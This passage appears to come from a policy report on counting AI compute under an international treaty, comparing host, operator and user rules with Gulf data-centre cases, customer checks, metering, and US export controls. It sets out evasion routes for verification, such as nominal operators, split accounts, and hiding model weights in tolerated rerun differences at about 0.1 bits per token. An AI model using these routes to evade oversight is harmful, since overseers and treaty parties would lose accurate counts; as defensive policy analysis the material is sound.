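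Each of these replies replaces a test that a clerk could check with one that a lawyer would have to judge. Tax authorities face the same problem. Many can disregard a transaction whose main purpose is to avoid tax, but the taxpayer can take them to court. The parties to an AI agreement would have to create a panel to settle such disputes, and the United States and China would both have to let it read their companies' leases and shareholder agreements.

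They might refuse, in which case the treaty could count any chip against the host until the chip's owner proved that it belonged to another state. The November rule contains a similar presumption. Holland & Knight report that if a foreign data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customer checks, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a restricted use. A host that could lose allowance over missing documents could insist on seeing them before it connected the power.

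## What happens if compute counts against the operator's state?

Under the operator rule, a chip counts against the home state of the company that runs it, whoever owns it and wherever it is. As under the owner rule, the verifier would have to decide which state the company belongs to. Negotiators would also have to agree on what running a chip means, because several companies share that work at a large data centre.

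### Three kinds of operator

The facility operator looks after power, cooling and physical security. The cloud operator manages the machines' software, gives customers access to the chips and can revoke that access. The scheduler assigns jobs to chips and sets when they run.

| Role | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's capacity at Khazna | Nebius's share of Oxagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility operator | Probably Khazna | Khazna | DataVolt |
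| Cloud operator | Probably Oracle | Probably Microsoft | Nebius |
| Scheduler | Probably OpenAI | Microsoft or its customers | Nebius or its customers |

The entries for Stargate UAE are inferences. CSET expects the Emirati side to run the facilities and American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle to run the core AI systems, but described the details as pending in its October 2025 study.

In the Abu Dhabi example, the whole site would count against the UAE if "operator" meant the facility operator, and against the United States if it meant the cloud operator or the scheduler. At Oxagon, the choice of definition could move Nebius's chips from the Saudi total to the Dutch one.

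The facility operator is the easiest to identify, but in all three cases it comes from the host state, so counting by facility operator would give the same totals as the host rule. Counting by scheduler would often give the same result as counting by user, because a customer that rents whole machines usually schedules its own jobs. The cloud operator is therefore the most useful choice, and a treaty could define it as the company that can grant and revoke access to the chips. A company that runs chips only for itself would be its own cloud operator.

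### Cloud companies as intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should supervise AI developers partly through the companies that supply their compute. Governments already use banks this way, requiring them to identify their customers, keep records and stop suspicious payments. Far fewer companies can supply compute for the most advanced AI than can offer bank accounts, so regulators would have fewer firms to deal with.

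Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies protect AI models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, check that customers' activities match what they have declared, and cut off customers who break the rules. Cloud companies already do much of the record-keeping for billing and maintenance, and they can already close an account. Heim and colleagues consider record-keeping and cutting off customers highly feasible. They think companies could probably also verify large customers' identities and recognise a large training run.

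Under the operator rule, a stock limit requires the verifier to know how many chips each operator runs. A flow limit also requires it to know how much work those chips did, which raises the same metering problems as the user rule. A cloud company can't confirm what data a customer used for training, or block a particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data, but neither limit requires it to do these things.

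Developers could try to hide a large training run by splitting it between cloud companies, so Heim and colleagues want the companies to file standardized reports that regulators can combine. Splitting a run would make less difference to national totals, because each operator would still count its own chips. It would lower the total only if one of the operators belonged to a state outside the agreement.

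Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about the United States and built their case study on Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The order called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could move to countries with weaker supervision unless several governments adopted the scheme, but they leave the international legal questions to later research.

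### What the United States can require abroad

American law already applies to American cloud companies abroad in some respects. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the CLOUD Act compels them to disclose data they control wherever they store it. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to help the state's intelligence services, including abroad. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 also reach some overseas data centres.

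None of this gives the United States a general power to control data centres abroad. The CLOUD Act covers the disclosure of data, so the United States would probably need a new law to make Oracle report all its chips in Abu Dhabi to a treaty body, or shut them down when the United States exceeded its allowance. Emirati law might forbid Oracle to comply. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host governments, as it has done over data since the CLOUD Act.

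The operator rule could also weaken the influence that makes it attractive. Richardson and colleagues suggest that Washington encourage American firms to keep running data centres in strategically important places. Washington would have a reason to discourage them if each data centre counted against the American allowance. If Oracle handed a cluster to a local company, the American total would fall, but the United States would lose its best source of information about what the chips were doing.

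### The study of 775 data centre projects

The catalogue by Richardson and colleagues is the best guide to how much compute American companies run abroad. In 2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres, supercomputers and national clouds in 193 countries, asking the same question for each. They checked the sources by hand and found projects in 123 countries.

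A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. A company that supplied only money or hardware didn't qualify.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
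| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies' share of the value is much larger than their share of the projects because they tend to run the largest ones. Richardson and colleagues put the share of value under foreign operators at about 53%. That seems slightly too high, because it includes the full 5% run by Chinese companies, most of which is in China. Chinese companies' projects outside China account for about 1% of the value, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

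The larger uncertainty comes from the projects with no identified operator. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute, counting both what is on American soil and what American companies run elsewhere. They assume that none of the unidentified operators is American. If American companies ran three-quarters of these projects by value, as they do where the operator is known, the figure would be about 88%.

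Investment value is also a rough measure of compute. It can distinguish a much larger project from a smaller one, but a billion dollars buys more capacity where construction is cheap or the buyer gets a bulk discount. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and the projects date from 2008 to 2024, a period in which chips improved enormously. Some of the money was for data centres that were only planned, and about 12% of projects had run into serious setbacks. Searching for "sovereign" projects may have favoured those with government support.

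The study came out in July 2026, but its data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and leave out the Gulf campuses. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for the first phase, the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would cost about $38 billion, roughly a tenth of the value of all 775 projects. Adding it with Oracle as operator would raise the American share from 48% to about 53%, while adding it with Khazna would lower the share to about 43%. The researchers' definition would allow either. (CSET estimates the cost at only $14.4 billion, which would reduce the difference from ten points to about four.)

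### Territory, provider and chip maker

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* (a reposted paper on AI compute sovereignty), compare three ways of measuring a country's AI compute, based on what is on its territory, which companies own the data centres, and which companies supply the chips. Their data come from nine large cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe.

The nine companies have 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. A cloud region is a group of large, connected data centres. The United States has 26 of these regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. But only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centres run by one of their own companies in the sample. Most of the other host countries would therefore have low totals under an operator rule, at least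 for these nine companies.

That conclusion may not hold for the Gulf, because the sample leaves out smaller local providers and includes neither Core42 nor Humain. It also counts regions rather than chips, and regions can differ greatly in size. Counting by chip maker would be even less useful for a treaty, because Nvidia supplies most of the chips and so nearly everything would count against the United States.

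Official statistics are more useful for the host rule. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, an OECD paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), groups public cloud compute by location. An agreement that counted compute by operator would need new figures.

### American and local operators in the Gulf

Microsoft's work with G42 is the clearest Gulf case of an American cloud operator with enforceable rights over its local partner. Microsoft (2024) announced the companies' Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement alongside its investment in G42. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on security, export controls, data protection and customer checks.

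The agreement's text is still secret, but CSET reports that G42 agreed to screen out Chinese customers and that a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every three months. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of going to an Emirati court.

These terms give Microsoft a good reason to keep records, but they would be of little use to a treaty verifier, because the two companies supervise each other and arbitration may end with a payment long after a breach. The agreement also appears to cover only the cloud that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. When CSET published its study, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement.

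G42 has a controlled system for other American chips, called the Regulated Technology Environment. It restricts physical and remote access, screens staff, and monitors and logs activity. G42 also plans to verify the chips' location and track their use cryptographically. According to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release, the system will govern the chips the United States has approved for the company.

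If the system works as G42 describes, an Emirati operator could keep records as good as an American one's. Good records would then be a reason to count by operator, but not to insist on American operators. The system could also make the operator harder to identify. If G42 controlled access to chips on which Oracle ran the cloud service, both companies could cut off a customer, and the treaty would need a rule for which one counts as the operator.

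Reported plans for chip exports would divide the UAE's compute between Emirati and American operators. CSET puts the exports at up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with G42 operating a fifth of them and American firms the rest. At the maximum, and at 2.5 H100-equivalents a chip, G42's share would fill the UAE's example allowance of 1 million H100-equivalents in four years. The American firms' share would add 1 million a year to the US total.

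In Saudi Arabia, the operator can differ between Humain's projects. Amazon Web Services would run the cloud service in the "AI Zone" that it and Humain announced in 2025, while Humain would operate its Nvidia systems itself. Identical chips would therefore count against the United States in the first project and Saudi Arabia in the second.

Local companies also run clouds on foreign software. CSET cites Bleu, which works with Microsoft in France, and T-Systems, which works with Google Cloud in Germany. Such arrangements may become more common, since CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many countries now demand full operational control of their clouds, and some also want majority local ownership.

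An operator rule would count such a cloud against the local company's state if the company's staff controlled access to the chips. But the foreign supplier might still provide software updates and essential technical help. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that products sold as sovereign often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies without ending it. The treaty would have to accept some dependence, or almost every cloud using American software would count as American.

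### Who could switch off Stargate UAE?

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines operational control as the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on them. At Stargate UAE, Oracle and OpenAI would probably be best able to observe what the chips were doing, but the UAE would have more power over the site.

If the UAE wanted the cluster shut down and the American companies refused, the UAE would almost certainly win. State-backed companies plan electricity generation and transmission, according to Zanon, and two of them are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. Khazna's chief commercial officer told Khaleej Times that the company relies on outside suppliers for its power. Backup generators could keep the machines running for a time after the power was cut, but the police could enter the site and turn them off.

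If Washington ordered the companies to stop and the UAE objected, the result would be less certain. Oracle could probably close accounts and lock the management software remotely, and OpenAI could delete its models from the site. The work would stop, but the chips would remain in Abu Dhabi. G42's engineers might be able to wipe the machines and install other software, especially if G42 owned them. This could be slow without American help, but there is too little public information about the site to say how slow.

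CSET warns that, without clear legal terms, the host country's sovereignty over the physical site may override American influence. The United States could respond by withholding new chips and technical support. This would hurt the UAE over time but would not disable the chips it already had.

The agreement would therefore need a rule for a cluster that changed hands in a dispute. If the UAE took over the site and Oracle lost access, the chips should count against the UAE instead of the United States from the day Oracle lost control. The verifier would have to confirm that the dispute was real, because a staged one would free up just as much of the American allowance.

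### Changing the operator on paper

A management contract is probably the easiest way to exploit the rule. A chip owner could hire a cloud company to run its cluster, much as hotel owners often hire an international chain to run a hotel under the chain's name. Suppose G42 owned a cluster that took the UAE over its limit. It could hire an operator from a country with unused allowance but keep the right to approve every customer and dismiss the operator at a month's notice. The chips would count against the operator's country, while G42 still made the important decisions.

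A treaty could disregard an operator that must follow the owner's instructions. But ordinary contracts also give owners some say, for instance over security or which customers to accept, so the verifier would have to judge whether the operator could refuse an instruction without losing the contract.

An American company could use a local brand to lower the compute total counted against the United States. An Emirati company would put its name on the service, sign up the customers and send the bills, while American engineers ran the machines from Seattle. To a customer, this might look the same as a cloud run by Emirati staff. The verifier could tell the two apart by checking who held the administrator accounts and who could lock the other side out.

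Companies could also change the operator just before a counting date. Oracle might transfer its contract to Core42 on 30 December and take it back in January, while the same engineers kept running the site. This would move the whole site to the UAE's total and back. The agreement could require 90 days' notice of a transfer and divide the site's compute between the operators' states according to how long each operator ran it that year. It could also keep counting the chips against the old operator's state until the new operator had replaced the passwords and access keys.

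If nobody could identify the operator, the chips could count against the host, as under the owner rule. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for more than half of their projects, so this default might apply often at first. But some of those projects were only planned, and inspectors with access to contracts should do much better than researchers relying on public sources.

### The records a verifier would need

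The verifier would need to compare the contracts with what happened in the control room.

| Record | What the verifier would check |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Which serial numbers belong to each operator's cluster, including chips the operator uses itself |
| Operating contracts | Who may choose customers, give instructions and end the contract |
| Access records | Who holds administrator accounts and encryption keys, and from which country they log in |
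| Staff records | Which company employs and directs the engineers, including those on loan |
| Handover records | When control changed, and whether the former operator lost access |
| Capacity changes | How many chips, buildings and megawatts the site has gained since the last report |

Access records would be the hardest to collect. An operator might reasonably refuse to hand over a live list of administrators and keys, since a thief could use it to break into the cluster. Inspectors could instead view the list on site and ask staff to block a test account. This would also show whether a local operator could act without calling its foreign software supplier.

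Operators need to report their capacity because large sites can grow in small steps. CSET describes a hypothetical Gulf operator with 100,000 licensed chips that adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each change looks minor, but the site ends up far larger than the one officials approved. Under national allowances, the operator would have to include every added chip in its next report, even if the export licence didn't require a new review.

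## What happens if compute counts against the user's state?

Under the user rule, compute counts against the home state of whoever runs AI workloads on the chips. If OpenAI rented a cluster in Abu Dhabi, its work there would use up part of the American allowance, just as it would in Norway or Texas.

One argument for this rule is that an agreement would limit chips because of the models trained and run on them, and the user decides which models those are. The user also keeps any model it trains. After a training run in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI could copy its new model to servers anywhere, while G42 and Oracle would have the same chips as before. Of the four rules, only this one would also prevent a state that had filled its own allowance from gaining anything by renting chips that would otherwise count against another state.

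A rental is also easier to end than a sale is to reverse. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a government can't take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can restrict or shut off a customer's access at any time. A state close to its limit could tell its companies to rent less compute, without anyone having to move hardware.

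The main drawback is that users change much more often than hosts, owners or operators. A chip may run one company's jobs in the morning and another's in the evening, and perhaps only the operator's logs would record the change.

### Tenant, developer or customer

The "user" could be the tenant that reserves the chips, the developer that runs the job or the people who query the finished model. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI would probably be both tenant and developer. At Oxagon, Nebius would be DataVolt's tenant, but a Korean start-up that trained a model on Nebius's cloud would be the developer.

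For training, the developer is the better choice, because it decides how large the run is and normally keeps the model. Commissioned work is the exception. If OpenAI trained a model for an Emirati ministry and handed over the only copy, the compute would count against the United States although the UAE had the model. A treaty could count exclusive commissions against the customer's state, but it couldn't treat every transferred model this way, since a developer may sell one model in ten countries or publish it for anyone to download.

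Inference, or running a finished model to answer requests, is harder to assign. Suppose the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi used 40% of its capacity for training and 60% for ChatGPT, and that 10% of the ChatGPT requests came from the UAE, 40% from India and the rest from other countries outside the United States. These percentages are all invented. The table gives each country's share of the work in H100-equivalents.

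| Who counts as the user | United States | UAE | India | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for everything | 2.02 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI for training, people who query the model for inference | 808,000 | 121,000 | 485,000 | 606,000 |

In the second row, India loses 485,000 H100-equivalents of its allowance to a site it has no authority over, and it could lower the figure only by blocking or restricting ChatGPT. OpenAI would also have to record where each request came from, and people can disguise their location. If a Kenyan bank built its chatbot on an OpenAI model, the treaty would need a rule for whether the bank or its customers counted as the user. Treating the company that runs the model as the user is much simpler.

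Washington could reasonably object that chatbots serving people all over the world would then count against the American allowance. One answer would be a separate, larger allowance for inference, but the verifier would then have to tell inference from training. Egan and Heim note that both can take a lot of compute and that a cloud company doesn't always know which a customer is doing. They suggest looking at the type of cluster the customer ordered and how its chips are connected. That might not be enough, because some training consists largely of running a model and grading its answers. A company short of training allowance would have an incentive to call such work inference.

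### Metering the work

The verifier would need the rental contracts, the identity behind each account, a record of any subletting, and the chip-hours each tenant had reserved and used. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour.

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" for a similar purpose. If the United States ever let foreign cloud companies buy its chips on condition that they sold only a limited amount of compute to non-American customers, an auditor would have to check the sales. The cloud company would first collect its billing records and the logs that show which chips it assigned to whom. It would then calculate each customer's compute:

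compute = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a tenant reserved 10,000 H100s for 30 days, used them 70% of the time and achieved 40% of their top speed while they were running. Its compute would be 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.81 million seconds × 10,000 chips, or about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the agreement counted every reserved hour at the same 40%, the total would be about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first figure is closer to the compute the tenant used, but the second is easier to check because the reserved hours are in the contract.

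Where nobody measures utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would assume a standard rate or infer the work from power consumption. A standard rate favours tenants whose engineers are skilled enough to exceed it. If the auditor assumed 40% and the tenant achieved 55%, the report would leave out more than a quarter of the work.

Finally, the cloud company would add up each customer's jobs, compare the total with the hours it had billed, and report twice a year. A verifier could also compare the tenants' records with the site's total capacity. A cluster of 100,000 chips can supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so if the tenants' records came to 1.9 million, the operator should be able to show that chips were idle or under repair for the other 500,000.

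Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They rely on ordinary billing data, but no export regulator uses them yet. In the Gulf, G42 is developing a framework to make the end use of compute more transparent, which might eventually supply some of the records.

To limit the intrusion, they suggest auditing only large customers in high-risk countries. A system of national allowances would have to count everyone else too, because thousands of small customers may together use a great deal of compute. It could count the compute used by all customers below a certain size against the operator's state, without identifying them.

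### The identity behind an account

Egan and Heim wrote their customer-identity scheme for the United States in 2023, but it is still a useful list of what a cloud company can find out about its customers. They modelled it on the checks that banks make, and it would have applied to customers who used at least as much compute as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models.

The cloud company would collect such a customer's registration papers, the names of its directors, and the names and nationalities of anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control. It would ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. It would also keep a running total of chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks.

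Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a leading developer or at least as much as one. A high threshold can therefore work for finding dangerous training runs, but not for adding up a national total.

Verifying a customer's name doesn't settle its nationality either. A start-up registered in Delaware, with Emirati investors and engineers in London, raises the same questions as a chip owner with mixed shareholders. Avellar and Grunewald would also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, but they rate this check low because a determined buyer can acquire a company with a plausible reason to need chips.

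The banks' history suggests that cloud companies would need more than instructions to comply. Egan and Heim report that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and to more attempts by customers to avoid them.

### Checking workloads without exposing secrets

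Metering shows how much computing a tenant did, but not what the tenant computed. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to keep even the cloud company from seeing the data. A verifier who doubted that a job belonged to the declared user would need evidence from the job itself, in a form that didn't reveal the model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) explains how *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into parts. The verifier has to establish that the operator described its declared workloads correctly, that the agreement allows them, that the same cluster ran nothing else, and that there are no undeclared chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest tapping the network cables as one layer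 of evidence.

Cankaya and colleagues have worked out a design for such taps, which would record all traffic in and out of a cluster:

1. Every cable to the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites spare fields in the messages' technical headers and sends the messages on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't easily hide information in either.
3. It calculates a hash of each batch of content. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the content changes but doesn't reveal it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the content.
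4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching content to a secure facility, which reruns the computation to see whether the results agree, without showing the content to the verifier.

The verifier could check a random sample of records. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false one with 96% probability. Optical splitters in the cables would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

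The complete gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second. A single typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean message headers at full speed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published software meant to make a large model give exactly the same results each time, which would make reruns much more reliable. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They treat the secure facility and the search of the site for hidden cables or radios as separate problems for others to solve.

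The largest gap in the design is that an operator could hide information in a model's answers. Reruns on today's systems may differ slightly from the original, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. An operator could use these differences to send about 0.1 bits of secret information with each token, or fragment of text. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Under the user rule, a company could therefore secretly train a model on rented chips and still send it to its home country.

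The design also fits a company that uses its own data centre better than it fits a rented one. The operator must store everything that enters or leaves, but tenants may not let it keep their data in readable form, so they would have to store some of the evidence themselves. And because the hashes cover content and not connection data, they wouldn't show which country a request came from. (Both points are inferences from the design.)

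### Chinese companies renting abroad

The best-documented cases of companies using compute abroad involve Chinese companies, which can't lawfully buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. Citing the Financial Times, Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, have trained parts of their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Both leased the chips from non-Chinese companies that owned and ran the data centres.

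ByteDance's largest known plan, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, was to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud would own and operate them, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion. Aolani then had roughly $100 million worth, and it was unclear who was paying for the rest.

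A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s under the US government's performance measure, so the cluster would equal about 82,000 H100s, or about 4% of China's estimated total. The host rule would count it against Malaysia, and the user rule would count it against China. Under the owner or operator rule, the country it counts against would depend on Aolani's nationality. Aolani works in Malaysia, but its holding company is in the Cayman Islands and its founding investors include a Singaporean venture-capital firm, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani said its customers don't own the chips or have any claim to them.

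A smaller case shows how much a user can influence where chips go. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth about $100 million. The buyer ordered the chips only after the Indonesian operator had found its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Trump administration has also alleged that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and the company reportedly sought access in Europe too, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

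Most of this comes from a few newspapers' unnamed sources, and the Malaysian cluster was still only planned when the reports appeared. There seems to be no public estimate of the total compute Chinese companies rent abroad, so a verifier would have almost no information to start from.

### What US law says about remote access

For nearly twenty years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security did not regard cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In October 2023 it restricted shipments of advanced chips to other countries "for" Chinese companies, but did not say whether that included renting the chips to them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that a May 2025 policy statement treated cloud companies' training of models for Chinese firms as a warning sign of use for weapons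 of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement did not ban such rentals outright.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one site, and access through an intermediary counts too. So does compute used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already provide such access have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

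American officials have therefore included the tenant, the developer and the developer's customer in one rule. That works for a restriction, because a single forbidden party is enough to trigger it, but an allowance has to count each chip-hour against a single state.

The bureau also maintains that its 50% test for remote users has applied since 2023, and it has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But its legal authority is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity sold as a service. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

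That bill would let the bureau license remote access directly and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it was still pending in the Senate in November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

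Even if the November rule survives, it would not give a treaty body a count of China's compute. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company renting in Texas is outside it. The threshold also applies to each site or linked group of sites. A company could in principle rent 700 H100s at each of 100 unconnected data centres, 70,000 in all, and stay outside the rule as long as it wasn't the main user of any of them. A user rule would have to add up each company's rentals across sites.

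### Exploiting the user rule

A company could try to make its compute count against another state, or none, by using intermediaries or hiding how much it used. To counter this, an agreement could set a default, as under the owner rule. Every chip-hour would count against the operator's state, or the host, until the operator's records linked it to a user from another state.

The default would be most useful when compute is resold through several companies. Oracle might rent chips to a Dutch company, which rents them to a broker in Kenya, which rents them to an American developer. If inspectors stopped at the first contract, the compute would count against the Netherlands. Under the default, it would count against the operator's state until someone named the developer, so Oracle would have a reason to forbid subletting without disclosure.

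Counting reserved capacity as used by default would also discourage tenants from hiding their use of it. A tenant might reserve 100,000 chips, report that half were idle and run a training job on that half anyway. Under the default, the hours reported as idle would count as used until the logs and power records showed that the chips had been idle. Honest tenants with idle chips would have to keep good records or hand back what they didn't need.

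A customer could split one project among several accounts to avoid checks, much as bank customers broke up large payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called "structuring". Splitting doesn't change a national total if every account is traced to the same state, but it can if small accounts escape the checks. A default rule would keep their compute in the world total, though it might count it against the wrong state. A single operator could look for accounts that belong together. Several operators would have to share information about their customers, and Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict this. They suggest a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names they have in common without showing each other their full lists. Splitting is less practical for a large training run, which works best on closely connected chips, than for inference.

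The default would do little about affiliates. An American developer could set up a company in Kenya, give it a contract and real staff, and have it rent the chips. The records would be in order and would point to Kenya. Counting a subsidiary against its parent's state would cover that company, but not an independent contractor that trains a model and sells it to the American developer. Financing can also link companies that look separate. The Business Times reports that an Alibaba subsidiary has financed a Malaysian company connected to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud operator. Such a loan doesn't prove who uses the chips, but it would justify a closer look at the tenants.

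Counting the compute against a state would matter only if that state was short of allowance. If the United States had plenty, Oracle would be under little pressure to identify its users. Counting it against the host state instead would put the pressure on a government that can send in inspectors but doesn't hold the logs.

A default could also push operators to turn away legitimate customers. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia had already decided not to sell to buyers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers* reports, citing CNBC, that after the November rule took effect, sellers began refusing cloud companies that rented any chips to Chinese customers. Under a treaty, operators might likewise refuse tenants from countries where company records are hard to check.

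Operators would also be tempted to exaggerate how much compute their foreign customers used, because every chip-hour that Oracle, for example, assigned to a foreign tenant would leave more room in the American allowance. The tenant's government would have to confirm the figure before those chip-hours moved from the American total to its own.

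## Have governments already rationed AI chips by country, and how did they count?

At least one government has tried. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published export rules, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that capped AI computing power for most countries. The department counted chips mainly by host country, but companies it approved had their own limits. The same cluster in Abu Dhabi could therefore count against the UAE's cap or not, depending on who bought the chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, before companies had to comply, and has since dealt with the Gulf through separate arrangements.

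### The allocation for each country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups. The first contained the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy advanced chips for use within the group without a licence, and these countries had no national limits. The second contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The bureau would normally refuse licence applications for this group.

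Every other country was in the middle group. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed names the UAE, India, Israel and Poland as examples, and Saudi Arabia belonged there too because it is on neither of the other lists. Each middle-group country had the same allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, regardless of population.

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, but each counts for half as much, so its TPP is the same at either length. Negotiators could use a unit like this to avoid some of the trouble with Epoch AI's 8-bit figures.

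The allocation works out at about 50,000 H100s per country. A government could double it by giving the United States security assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Even doubled, the allocation would have been less than half of what Epoch AI expects the first two buildings of Stargate UAE to hold.

### Which chips counted

The bureau described the allocation as a maximum "installed base", which implies a limit on the stock of chips in a country. In practice, officials would have added up the TPP in the export licences they approved for each country from 2025 onwards. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count, so officials would not have needed to inspect data centres or find out how many chips a country already had.

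Applicants had to attach a purchase order or a similar contract for the exact quantity they wanted, and licences would generally last a year. This should have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation without a real order. Once the licences reached the limit, the bureau would refuse further applications.

Chips would stop counting if they broke, went missing, moved elsewhere or were sold on. That is fair to the host, but it gives owners a reason to report working chips as broken, and licence records alone wouldn't show that those reports were false.

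A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These small orders did not count towards the national limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Thirty unrelated companies could therefore have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than their country's allocation for all three years. Subsidiaries of one parent had to share a single small-order limit, so a company couldn't raise its limit by registering shell companies.

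A small order normally counted against the limit of the company that owned the chips. If that company was headquartered in the United States or a close ally, the bureau let it choose to count the order against the limit of the company that would operate the chips instead.

Chips passing through a factory or warehouse on their way to a customer elsewhere did not count either. The companies handling them had to record what entered and left each site and update those records at least every six months.

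The official text is less clear about a company from a middle-group country that built in an allied one. If G42 had bought chips for a data centre in France, it would have needed a licence because its headquarters are in Abu Dhabi. But the bureau planned to total licences by destination, and France had no allocation, so on a literal reading the chips would have counted against no country. The bureau could also have counted them against the UAE, since it applied the country allocations to companies based in the middle group as well as to places in it.

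### Companies with their own limits

A company could keep its chips out of the country count by becoming one of two kinds of "validated end user", a buyer whose security the bureau had checked in advance.

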